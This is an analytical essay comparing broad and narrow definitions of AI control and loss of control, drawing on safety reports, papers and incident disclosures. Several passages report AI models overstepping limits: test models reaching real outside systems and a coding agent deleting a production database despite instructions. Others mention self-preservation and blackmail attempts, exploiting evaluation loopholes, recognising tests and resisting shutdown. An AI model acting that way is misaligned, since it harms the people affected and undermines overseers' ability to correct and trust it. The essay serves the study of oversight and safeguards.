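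Diplomats use "human control" much more loosely. China's account of the November 2026 talks between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump says the two countries should ensure AI is "always under human control", but doesn't specify what that requires (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Xi had used similar words at talks in Washington in September (Guangming Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). In the narrower American account of the November talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Involvement is a weaker requirement than control, since a soldier who approves a target every few seconds is involved in every decision but may have little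 control over the outcome.

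## The narrow definition: AI that may resist

The narrow definition of AI control covers only measures meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model is misaligned and tries to defeat them. Article 14 does not assume that the system is working against its overseers, though they may be rushed or too trusting, as the previous section described. Researchers have used the term in this narrow sense since December 2023, when Greenblatt and colleagues published a paper on the subject.

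The same idea appears in broader works, sometimes without the name. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, is about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is training and supervision that help produce an aligned model. The second is security measures around the model, such as monitoring and access control, which can limit harm "even if the model is misaligned". Only the second could count as AI control under the narrow definition, while the broad definition includes both.

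The words "even if" describe an assumption that designers make about the model but may not believe. Similarly, a bank can require two keys to open its vault without accusing the manager of theft.

### Why assume the worst

The best reason for the narrow definition is that some safeguards work only if the model cooperates. For example, a company that wants to know which files an agent has opened can ask the agent for a list or have the operating system keep a log. If the agent is honest, the two records agree and asking is simpler. If the company doubts the agent's honesty, a list with nothing unusual on it is poor evidence, because a dishonest agent would supply one too. The log is useful in both cases, provided the agent can't alter it.

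Let *R* be the event that a model is misaligned and resists its safeguards. The probability of harm is then

P(harm) = P(*R*) × P(harm | *R*) + P(not *R*) × P(harm | not *R*)

Alignment work is meant to make P(*R*), the probability that the model resists, small, but developers have no safe way to measure it directly. Control in the narrow sense lowers P(harm | *R*), the probability of harm if the model does resist. If safeguards keep that probability to 1 percent, resistance adds at most one percentage point to the total risk, even if the model is certain to resist. A safeguard that depends on the model's cooperation does not lower P(harm | *R*), so it provides no such limit.

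*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives some reasons to take *R* seriously. The loopholes that models find in evaluations are now a leading concern among evaluation designers, and models can often tell when they are being tested, which makes good results less trustworthy. In controlled experiments, models have attempted self-preservation and blackmail under specific circumstances. The Consensus calls these attempts possible early warnings, but they don't show how large P(*R*) is in ordinary use. The argument for the narrow definition requires only that nobody can rule resistance out, even if P(*R*) is small.

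The same formula shows why resistance can't be the only concern. Suppose P(*R*) is 1 percent, a resisting model does harm half the time, and any other model does harm 2 percent of the time. The total risk is about 2.5 percent, and ordinary failures account for four-fifths of it. Perfect protection against resistance would reduce the total to about 2 percent, while halving the rate of ordinary failures would reduce it to about 1.5 percent. But if each harmful act by a resisting model does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary failure, resistance accounts for about 96 percent of the expected damage.

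### Four points of comparison

| | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | Any cause | The model's own aims |
| Systems covered | All AI systems | Advanced models and agents that could work against a safeguard |
| Standard of success | Holds in expected conditions | Holds against a capable opponent |
| Place of alignment | One mechanism among others | Assumed to have failed |

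Google DeepMind's paper divides the causes of severe harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. An agent might leak a customer list because a user told it to, because it has aims of its own, or because it confused two addresses. The leak could also be structural, if two companies' agents each followed a reasonable rule and the two rules together exposed the data. The broad definition of AI control can include safeguards against any of these leaks, but the narrow definition covers only safeguards against an agent with aims of its own.

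A single safeguard may protect against several causes of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends monitoring against both misuse and misalignment, and a program that checks outgoing mail might also catch a wrong address. That program is a control in the narrow sense only if its designers meant it to work against the agent as well as the user. Their intent can't be determined from the program's name, and it isn't always clear from the code.

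The narrow definition is of little use for simple systems. A spam filter can't plan or try to defeat safeguards, though it can still lose an important email. No sharp boundary separates a spam filter from an advanced agent, because the ability to recognise a safeguard and act against it comes in degrees. Even general uses of "control" may not cover all AI. The Singapore Consensus, for instance, covers only general-purpose systems and leaves out self-driving cars.

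The two standards of success can give very different results for the same safeguard. A 100-metre fence with a one-metre gap stops 99 of 100 sheep that wander into it at random points, but a fox that walks along it looking for a gap gets through every time. If *f*(*w*) is the chance that a safeguard fails in circumstances *w*, the sheep's chance of getting through is the average of *f*(*w*) over the circumstances that normally occur, which is 0.01 here. The fox's chance is the maximum of *f*(*w*) over the circumstances that an opponent can bring about, which is 1.

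Engineers also calculate worst cases. In the earlier example with the correction −0.7*x*, errors of at most 1 per step could never push the state beyond 2, even if an opponent chose the errors. *Out of Control* criticises many current alignment methods for lacking this worst-case robustness. But the bound of 2 assumes that the sensor is accurate and that each error is at most 1, and a capable opponent, unlike random noise, might look for ways to break those assumptions.

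A claim of control in the narrow sense is incomplete unless it specifies which AI the safeguards must hold against, just as a claim of robustness needs a list of disturbances. It can also go out of date sooner than a claim that a roof keeps out rain, because next year's rain will probably be much like this year's, while a safeguard that holds against this year's model may not hold against its successor.

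Meeting the higher standard can have drawbacks. *Position* accepts that a poorly designed layer of control can make a useful system brittle, overcautious or hard to deploy. That risk may be reasonable for an agent with access to a power grid, but a lawnmower can't scheme, so it makes no sense to hold its controls to the higher standard.

*Position* falls between the two definitions in how it treats alignment. It presents controllability as a complement to alignment, and holds that people need controllability when a system's default behaviour is "insufficient, contested, or unsafe". Behaviour can be contested without any misalignment, since two people with legitimate authority may disagree about what the system should do. *Position* also does not require that the system resist.

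The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes alignment from control in another way. It defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and control as the "ability to influence the behaviour of a system in a desired way", which includes adjusting or halting it. This definition of control is closer to the broad one, because it mentions no opponent and no particular cause of failure. But it leaves open whether people have this ability if they would lose it as soon as the system resisted, whereas under the narrow definition they would not have control in that case.

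### Both usages in one chapter

The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses "control" in both a general and a narrow sense in the same chapter. The chapter covers only the time after development and begins with the engineering sense of the word. Section 3.1 then covers "conventional" monitoring and intervention, which developers can add to many kinds of AI system, regardless of the system's intelligence. One example is a classifier that checks a chatbot's answers before users see them. Section 3.2 covers very capable systems that "may actively undermine attempts to control them", and presents controlling them as a particularly challenging frontier of the same field.

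This arrangement treats resistance as the hardest case of control rather than the whole subject. But the two sections overlap more than their titles suggest. Section 3.1 lists reliable monitoring despite deliberate evasion as an open problem and cites the 2023 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues, which section 3.2 also cites. The sections differ mainly in what they assume about the system, and a classifier could belong in either.

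Section 3.2 of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also warns that developers could use the ability to oversee highly intelligent systems to build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor. The Consensus calls research "safetywashing" if its stated motive is safety but it provides no net safety benefit. In the formula above, a control may lower P(harm | *R*) and still increase the total risk if it encourages a company to deploy models that are much more likely to resist.

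### "AI control systems" in American policy

Governments also use the term, though not always with a definition. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has a heading on investing in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The text under it, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends a programme to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability is the study of how models work inside, and adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand deliberate attacks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military, would lead the programme.

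The broad definition of AI control includes work on adversarial robustness. The plan, however, lists adversarial robustness alongside "AI control systems", which suggests that these systems do not include it. This is only weak evidence, since items in policy lists often overlap.

The plan's reasons don't point clearly to the narrow definition either. The plan says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict, and that this unpredictability is a problem in defence and other uses where lives are at stake. But a system can be unpredictable without resisting anyone. The same part of the plan proposes a hackathon to test AI systems for, among other things, "use control", which probably refers to who can use a system and for what.

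Under this wording, the programme's managers could fund safeguards against a model that resists, a feedback controller for a drone, or both. An applicant who wants to make a medical model more consistent has a strong case under the broad definition and almost none under the narrow one.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

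Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to an operational security failure and two alignment issues. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, described the models' behaviour as misaligned. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to do harm to complete their task.

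Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything or evade oversight, and no goals beyond the assigned task. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended. Its assessment of the fourth incident, which it discovered later, is preliminary.

On the broad definition, these were failures of more than one AI control mechanism. The isolation did not work, and training had not made the models careful enough. Other safeguards were missing. In August Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It said it had also needed explicit limits in the instructions, checks that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene in real time.

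The narrow definition is harder to apply, because it assumes both that the model is misaligned and that it tries to defeat the safeguards. According to the September assessment, the models were misaligned but did not try to evade oversight. The incidents are still relevant to AI control, even though they could be classed as ordinary security failures, because a safeguard that should hold against a model trying to defeat it should also hold when the model isn't trying.

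Whether the isolation was a control in the narrow sense depends on its purpose. If Anthropic and its testing partner intended it to contain a model whatever the model's aims, it was such a control, and it failed. If they intended it only to stop mistakes from affecting the outside world, it was not. In either case, the incidents provide no evidence about whether a properly sealed environment would contain a model that was trying to leave.

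The narrow definition does capture a difference that affects how to fix a failure. Anthropic contrasts its incidents with one that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier, in which models broke out of an isolated test environment. Under the broad definition, all of these are failures of control. But closing the open connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, while OpenAI's developers had already isolated their environment.

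The narrow definition also separates two of the measures that Anthropic now asks outside testers to take. One is to seal the environment by default. The other is to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction may well have helped in these incidents, but it works only if the model follows it, so it counts as AI control only under the broad definition.

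The broad definition is more practical for recording incidents because it does not require a settled view of the model's motives. Anthropic's view changed in less than six weeks, even though it had the transcripts and could run experiments on the models. In July, a public register limited to misaligned models would have left out the first three incidents, and in September it would have had to reconsider them. A register limited to models that resist would still leave them out. Under the broad definition, they were failures of control from the day Anthropic found them.

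## Control over an AI system and control over outcomes

The definitions so far concern people's power over an AI system. But people usually want this power to get something else, such as a fair trial or a parcel that arrives on time. They can lose control over such outcomes even if every AI system follows its instructions, and they don't need to direct every system they depend on to keep that control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines control in terms of people's goals.

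### Setting and achieving goals

Under this definition, someone is in control if they can choose "plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, provided the goals would not come about anyway. A goal is a desired state of the world or a range of such states, for example an office temperature between 18 and 22 degrees.

The definition excludes travelling faster than light, which is not plausibly attainable. It also excludes winning the lottery without cheating, which people can do, but not reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because the sun rises reliably whatever people do.

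Two probabilities explain these exclusions. Let *p*₁ be the probability that someone's goal comes about if they use the means they have, and *p*₀ the probability if they do nothing. Control requires *p*₁ to be high and clearly above *p*₀. With one ticket in a lottery of 14 million equally likely combinations, *p*₁ is 1 in 14 million. For the sunrise, both probabilities are practically 1. For a heated office in winter, *p*₁ might be 0.95 and *p*₀ 0.05. Chin and colleagues set no thresholds, because what counts as plausible or reliable depends on the context. For example, a moon landing was implausible for most of history but plausible by the middle of the twentieth century.

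They call whoever sets a goal the "entity" and the means of achieving it the "system". A delivery company is an entity, and its system includes trucks, schedules and drivers, who are also entities with goals of their own. An AI model is usually part of somebody's system, but a sufficiently goal-directed one may be an entity too. To be in control, an entity has to meet four requirements:

- It must be able to set goals and reset them. A tourist who is stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can take another road or book a later flight, but one who insists on the original route may lose the whole holiday.
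- Its system needs a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, like the feedback loops described earlier.
- The system needs requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever might get in the way. Capacity that it never uses does not count, as when a company saves fuel by never running its heating at full power.
- The goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with each other and with the overall goal. If one manager keeps hiring people to raise output while another keeps dismissing them to cut costs, each may be serving the company, but together they mostly produce staff turnover.

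Alignment in this sense applies to both people and AI, but only where their goals affect each other. A delivery driver's wish to learn the guitar after work doesn't interfere with the deliveries. Too much alignment can also reduce variety. If a company dictates every turn of the route, its drivers can't run private errands, but they also can't go around a flooded road.

According to Chin and colleagues, an entity is in control if it sets only plausible goals and has adequate means of achieving them. By this definition, even a prisoner who now hopes only for a tidy cell might be in control. Requiring the ability to reset goals helps exclude this case if that ability includes having a reasonable range of other goals within reach. This matters for AI because a recommendation system could narrow the gap between what people want and what they get by changing what they want. The *International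 AI Safety Report 2026* describes autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them, and it excludes values that result from manipulation or deception.

### Ashby's law and a flooded court

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), introduced the law of requisite variety in 1956. According to this law, the number of responses available to someone limits how far they can narrow the range of outcomes.

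Suppose that the weather would leave an office between 0 and 7 whole degrees below its target temperature, and that the heater has four settings, which add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. There are 8 disturbances and 4 responses. With the best setting for each kind of weather, the office ends up either on target or 1 degree below it. No four-setting heater could reduce these two outcomes to one. At any given setting, each kind of weather produces a different temperature, so a particular temperature can occur at most once per setting, which covers at most 4 of the 8 kinds of weather. The rest must lead to some other temperature. In general,

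number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

which gives 8/4 = 2 here. With eight suitable settings, the office could always be on target.

The law holds only if each response gives different outcomes for different disturbances. A roof does not meet this condition, because the same roof keeps out rain, hail and snow. The law also does not determine how good the outcomes are. A heater that adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees can limit the office to two temperatures as well, but one of them is 4 degrees too cold.

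Chin and colleagues apply the idea to courts, where AI-generated evidence is a problem because fakes are easier to make than to check. Suppose a court receives three recordings, each either genuine or fake, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. The judge has time to deal with only one recording individually and must admit or exclude the other two together, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possible responses. For any one response, each combination produces a different pattern of right and wrong decisions, so the judge cannot reduce the number of possible patterns below 8 ÷ 4 = 2. At best, the judge gets everything right when the other two recordings are both genuine or both fake, and makes one mistake when they differ.

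Even this result holds only if the judge knows which recordings are fake. A judge who has not examined the pair might admit two fakes or exclude two genuine recordings. In that case the court's sensing has also failed, and extra responses would not help until somebody improved it.

The court's options get worse as the number of recordings grows. If the court receives 400 recordings and its experts can examine only 40, the judge has to rule on the other 360 without their help. If half of those are fake, admitting them all lets in 180 fakes, and excluding them all throws out 180 genuine recordings.

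The court could hire more experts or reduce the number of disturbances it has to handle individually. A rule that excludes every recording without proof of origin would work somewhat like a roof, since it would treat many kinds of fake alike. But it would also exclude genuine recordings from people who cannot supply the proof. Chin and colleagues describe a similar measure at a large online archive of scientific papers. After a flood of mass-produced papers, the archive began requiring computer science reviews and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere before submission.

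They use "variety" more loosely than Ashby did, to include power, speed and reach. For example, they say that a fire brigade lacks variety if its hose does not reach the fire. Ashby's inequality shows that when there are too few responses, choosing among them more cleverly cannot make up for the shortage, but it can't be used to work out how long the hose should be.

### When obedience is not enough

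In the flooded court, every AI system may have obeyed its user by producing the recording the user asked for. Suppose that ten parties use the same court, and that filing an extra AI-made exhibit benefits the party that files it by 2 but harms each of the other nine by 1 through delays. Each party gains by filing, whatever the others do. If all ten file, each ends up with 2 − 9 = −7. All ten then have obedient AI systems but are worse off than if none of them had an AI system.

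A single organisation can also lose control in this way. Chin and colleagues give the example of the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while people took eleven on average. Klarna employed fewer people as a result, and so lost some of its capacity for work that wasn't routine. Its service deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and it began to hire again.

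Losing a skill does not always mean losing control over the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6 percent three months after AI support began. As an illustration, suppose that clinicians used to find 25 tumours per 1,000 patients, now find 23.5 without AI, and find 30 with it. If the AI is available for a share *a* of the patients, they find

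30*a* + 23.5(1 − *a*)

tumours per 1,000, which is more than 25 if *a* is above about 23 percent. The hospital would usually do better than before but would do worse during a long outage. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about matches. Few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but people with matches are better at lighting fires.

People can also keep control over an outcome without directing every part of the system that produces it. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company can offer its drivers a bonus for punctuality and let them choose how to drive. A hospital that cannot alter a supplier's AI model may still keep control over its patients' test results because it can switch to another supplier within a day.

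Alternatives help only if they do not fail at the same time. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 percent of the language-model services businesses used through programming interfaces. Models from different companies may also have similar weaknesses because their designs are alike and their training data overlap.

The broad definition of AI control covers only some of the ways to keep control over outcomes. It includes a safeguard that stops a model from forging recordings, but not a court's rules of evidence or a hospital's practice sessions without AI, because these protect the court or hospital without making the AI safer. The ISO definition of safety also leaves out political influence, so AI systems could be safe, reliable and robust in the ISO sense while people lost influence over how society is run.

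### What people lose

Published definitions of "loss of control" differ on what people lose. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying a duration or consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much stricter definition, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

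The report covers only "active" loss of control, which it distinguishes from "passive" loss, in which people rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions of society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include both. Carlsmith uses the term only for scenarios in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, and does not count voluntary transfers of power. Such transfers can still make a later loss of control easier, because an AI that already does most of a company's security work is well placed to sabotage that work.

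Sources also disagree about how serious an event must be to count as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. One policy practitioner interviewed for that paper called the concept "poorly defined to date". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks, which call for a different kind of response.

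In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, which they adapted from an American threshold for national-level events. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage.

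The scheme is meant to measure both the severity of a harm and its persistence, or how hard it is to stop. But Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, so the two axes of their graph show only one measurement. A market crash that lasts an hour and a fault that lasts ten years would appear at the same point if they cost the same. Cost also measures harm rather than loss of control, so an AI that nobody could switch off but only played chess would rank below one that caused an expensive accident and then stopped at the first command.

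*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over society and become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Economies and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, this reason disappears. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Society can drift away from human interests without any AI system rebelling, "even while each individual AI system successfully follows" its own local goals.

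AI systems could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. As an example of relative disempowerment, suppose that people's total spending rises from 100 to 150 while AI systems, which used to spend nothing, come to direct another 1,350. People are then 50 percent richer, but their share of all spending has fallen from 100 percent to 10 percent, and businesses have much less reason to make what people want. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

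*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is questionable because a society whose institutions work badly may also struggle to build chip factories and power stations. But the argument about incentives would still apply to any AI that had already replaced people.

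Two cases show how far the definitions differ. In a real incident cited by Stix and colleagues, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. In a hypothetical case, voters hand most public decisions to AI systems that follow instructions, and a generation later no human can do the work.

| Definition | What people lose | Deleted database | Voters hand over decisions |
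|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Power to direct, modify or shut down a model | Counts | Counts only if people can no longer direct or stop the models |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Control over general-purpose AI, permanently or at extreme cost | Does not count | "Passive" loss, which it treats separately |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Control over advanced AI, with no clear way to regain it | Does not count | Counts |
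| Carlsmith | Power, to rogue AIs | Does not count | Does not count |
| Stix and colleagues | Not specified, since they measure damage | Deviation, unless the damage is very large | Outside their scope |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Influence over resources and outcomes | Does not count | Counts |
| Chin and colleagues | Ability to set and achieve goals | Counts, for the goal of keeping the data | Counts, if voters can no longer reset public goals |

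The voters' case is harder to classify because no AI system has taken anything from them by force or deception. A definition based on power over AI can fail to cover it as long as the off switch works. Under a definition based on goals, it would also matter what would happen if somebody pressed the switch.

### Whether control is desirable or possible

In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Nyholm objects to the common assumption that more control is always better. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery. Nyholm therefore asks when complete control over robots and AI is clearly good and when there is something wrong with wanting it. According to Chin and colleagues, Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

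Considerable control over someone is often harmless. A parent who holds a child's hand beside a busy road controls much of what the child can do and does no wrong. But this doesn't settle whether complete control would be acceptable. Carlsmith thinks that if AI systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter in their own right, nearly all the techniques for keeping them from going rogue raise disturbing ethical questions.

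Chin and colleagues partly avoid the problem because their definition doesn't require people to have direct control over AI, but this helps only where people can reach their goals in other ways. The definition also doesn't consider whether the goals are good. A slave owner who reliably made a profit was in control by this standard, so we can't conclude that people ought to be in control just because they meet the definition.

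A different objection is that nobody controls complex societies. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 work by Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can disturb a political system or an economy but never command it, because such systems respond according to their own logic. They call control a "fantasy" and recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they mean by control. The delivery company shapes conditions when it offers a bonus, and if the parcels then arrive on time, it has achieved its goal.

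The two sides may agree about the methods and still disagree about how reliable the results are. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates to bring inflation down to 2 percent. If this raises the chance of success from 30 to 45 percent, the bank has influence but hardly control. If the chance rises to 90 percent, it makes sense to speak of control, even though the bank cannot tell any shop what to charge. At least one case counts against the view that large-scale control is always a fantasy. Governments learned that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer and agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually begun to recover.

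The goal-based definition may also be so broad that every failed plan counts as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues largely accept this. They say that people lose control all the time, as when they miss trains or governments lose elections, and that what matters is who has lost control and at what level. A commuter who misses a train may lose control over whether they arrive at nine but not over whether they keep their job. Similarly, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments and probably reached New York, but the iceberg opened five.

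They concede more than their definition requires. If control means achieving goals reliably, a commuter who catches 95 trains out of 100 is in control of catching trains, and the five misses are to be expected. A missed train is evidence of lost control only if it shows that the commuter is now less likely to catch the next one. Elections are different, because voters may exercise control by voting the government out.

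Even with this correction, the definition is too broad to trigger emergency measures. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will lead people to "cry wolf" over minor events and make others sceptical about serious ones. If a regulator required companies to report every "loss of control" in the goal-based sense, it would receive reports of late parcels as well as of models that nobody could shut down. To be useful, the rule would have to specify whose control it protects, over what, and how hard that control must be to regain before a loss has to be reported.

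## Which mechanisms count as control

A company that must show it controls its AI systems needs to know which measures count as control, but published lists differ widely. One includes everything from the voltage of computer chips to legislation, while another leaves out both. The broad definition covers every mechanism whose function is to keep an AI system safe, reliable and robust, but deciding whether a particular measure qualifies requires a more exact test.

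### A test in three parts

A mechanism passes the test if somebody can name three things:

- the property it protects, which must be the safety, reliability or robustness of an AI system
- the causal route by which it protects that property
- the evidence that this route works

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds and caps them at €200 a day. The property is safety, because wrong refunds would cost the shop money. The route is the payment service, which refuses any refund that would take the day's total above €200. The shop can get evidence by checking whether a €201 refund from a test account fails. A motto about responsible AI on the office wall may have the same purpose as the cap, but it has no route, because nobody can say what it changes in the agent.

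The evidence should show that the mechanism is in place and can affect the system as intended. It need not show that the mechanism always works, since a safeguard can fail and still be a control. Anyone who wants to rely on the mechanism must also know how much it lowers the probability of harm. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the models were supposed to be isolated so that they couldn't reach outside computers. A check would have shown that they still had a connection.

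A control mechanism must also work through the AI system. It can change the model, its inputs, what it can access, or what happens to its output in the setting where it works. A backup that lets a company undo its own agent's mistakes therefore counts as control, but a hospital's general defences against outside attackers do not.

### Three inventories

*Position* sorts mechanisms by where they act. Internal mechanisms change the model itself through training, its activations, or how it selects its next words. External mechanisms check the model's inputs and outputs or govern what an agent does. Li, Feng and Sun compiled this short list to argue that each kind gives only partial control.

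The longest list is the Alignment Control Stack in *Out of Control*, which has ten layers:

1. Physical infrastructure, such as memory that corrects its own errors
2. System software, such as limits on the resources a program can use
3. AI frameworks, such as a cap on the size of each training update
4. Model architecture, such as the number and type of layers in the network
5. Training process, such as the choice of data
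6. Behavioural output, such as filters
7. Interpretability, such as changes to a model's activations
8. Preference and reward, such as training on human preferences
9. Multi-agent and social, such as rules for communication between agents
10. Societal impact, such as legislation

Some entries in the stack fail the test because they protect the wrong property. Adjusting a processor's voltage saves energy, and storing a model's parameters less precisely makes the model smaller and faster, so both serve efficiency. Error-correcting memory is in the same layer as voltage adjustment, but it passes because a single flipped bit can make a result wrong. Engineers can tell from the layer where a measure acts, but they have to work out its purpose separately.

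*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, with ten principles:

- Least privilege: an agent has only the permissions that its current task requires.
- Traceable identity: people can tell which agent acted and on whose behalf.
- Auditability: people can reconstruct what the agent did.
- Validated deployment: release depends on tests suited to the agent's autonomy and setting.
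- Adversarial resilience: the agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks.
- Multi-agent stability: failures do not spread or build up as agents interact.
- Runtime assurance: the agent still behaves as it did when its developers approved it.
- Interruptibility: people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions.
- Legibility: people can understand why the agent acted.
- Human oversight: people make decisions at defined points, depending on the risk.

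Most of these are results that people want, and each needs one or more mechanisms to produce it. "Adversarial resilience", for example, is close to robustness. A developer who reports having it has named a property without saying which mechanisms produce it.

The inventories differ on training, law and hardware. Li, Feng and Sun count training as control, and the stack has two layers for it. None of the ten principles covers training, because the companion report excludes risks that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless using those models as agents makes the risks worse. Only the stack includes legislation as a control. The companion report cites laws as reasons for its principles and leaves liability to future research. It also mentions hardware that keeps an agent's data encrypted during processing, while *Position* has no hardware category.

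Even a single publication can classify the same mechanism in two ways. The Singapore companion report treats an agent's identity as part of its design, but the main report places the infrastructure for identifying agents under societal resilience, outside its chapter on control.

The companion report is also inconsistent about resistance to shutdown. It says its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, not agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue misaligned goals. Yet one of its reasons for interruptibility is that a capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals. A company could follow most of the ten principles carefully and still have little evidence of control in the narrow sense.

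### Before a system runs

A specification describes how a system should behave. Some developers publish theirs, often calling it a "constitution". A specification protects reliability most directly, because nobody can check that a system consistently behaves as intended without knowing what its developers intended. It doesn't change the system by itself, so it counts as control only once developers train or test the system against it. Specifications are hard to write for knowledge that has both good and bad uses, such as some laboratory protocols in biology.

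Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. Developers remove documents on a subject such as biological hazards before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, which the Singapore Consensus cites, this made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as safeguards added after pretraining did. Data filtering is especially useful for open-weight models, because a user who downloads one can switch off a filter that runs alongside the model but would have to teach the model the missing material. Researchers don't yet know which other capabilities data filtering works for.

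Unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model that already has it, has been less durable. According to Casper and colleagues, whom the Consensus also cites, the best methods resist only several hundred steps of training aimed at restoring the knowledge.

Preference training starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the main model to maximise

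*R* − *βD*

where *R* is the average score from the reward model, *D* measures how far the new model has moved from the original, and *β* sets the price of moving. Suppose one version of the model has *R* = 8 and *D* = 10, and another has *R* = 6 and *D* = 2. With *β* = 0.1 the scores are 7 and 5.8, so training favours the version that moved further. With *β* = 0.5 they are 3 and 5, and training favours the more cautious one. The reward term can make harmful answers rarer, while the penalty limits the damage if the reward model is wrong about unfamiliar answers.

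Li, Feng and Sun argue that such training does not guarantee obedience, citing work in which models often failed to put a provider's instructions ahead of a user's when the two conflicted.

Verification, which can include mathematical proofs about the software around a model, produces knowledge, and whether it improves safety depends on how people use that knowledge. A proof checker is a control if a company accepts an agent's code only after the checker has approved it, but not if engineers just run the checker and file the report.

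### While a system runs

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, and some methods act on each choice. One of these, controlled decoding, lowers the probability of continuations that look unsafe. *Position* describes it as more direct than training but fragile over long tasks, because it acts on individual choices and an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

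Activation steering shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, while model editing makes a lasting change by altering the parameters associated with a particular fact or behaviour. Suppose a medical model gives the wrong maximum dose for one drug. After an edit, according to *Out of Control*, developers should check whether the answer has changed, whether it is also right when the question is worded differently, and whether anything else has changed. The edit could correct that dose but disturb several others, which would make the model less reliable.

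Access limits restrict what an agent can do, however it behaves. Under least privilege, permissions change with the task, so an agent that needs to read a calendar for one task loses that permission when it moves on to invoices. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent works. Anthropic's engineers argue that a coding agent's sandbox needs to both protect files and restrict network connections. OpenAI's Codex agents have no network access by default and can edit files only in their current workspace.

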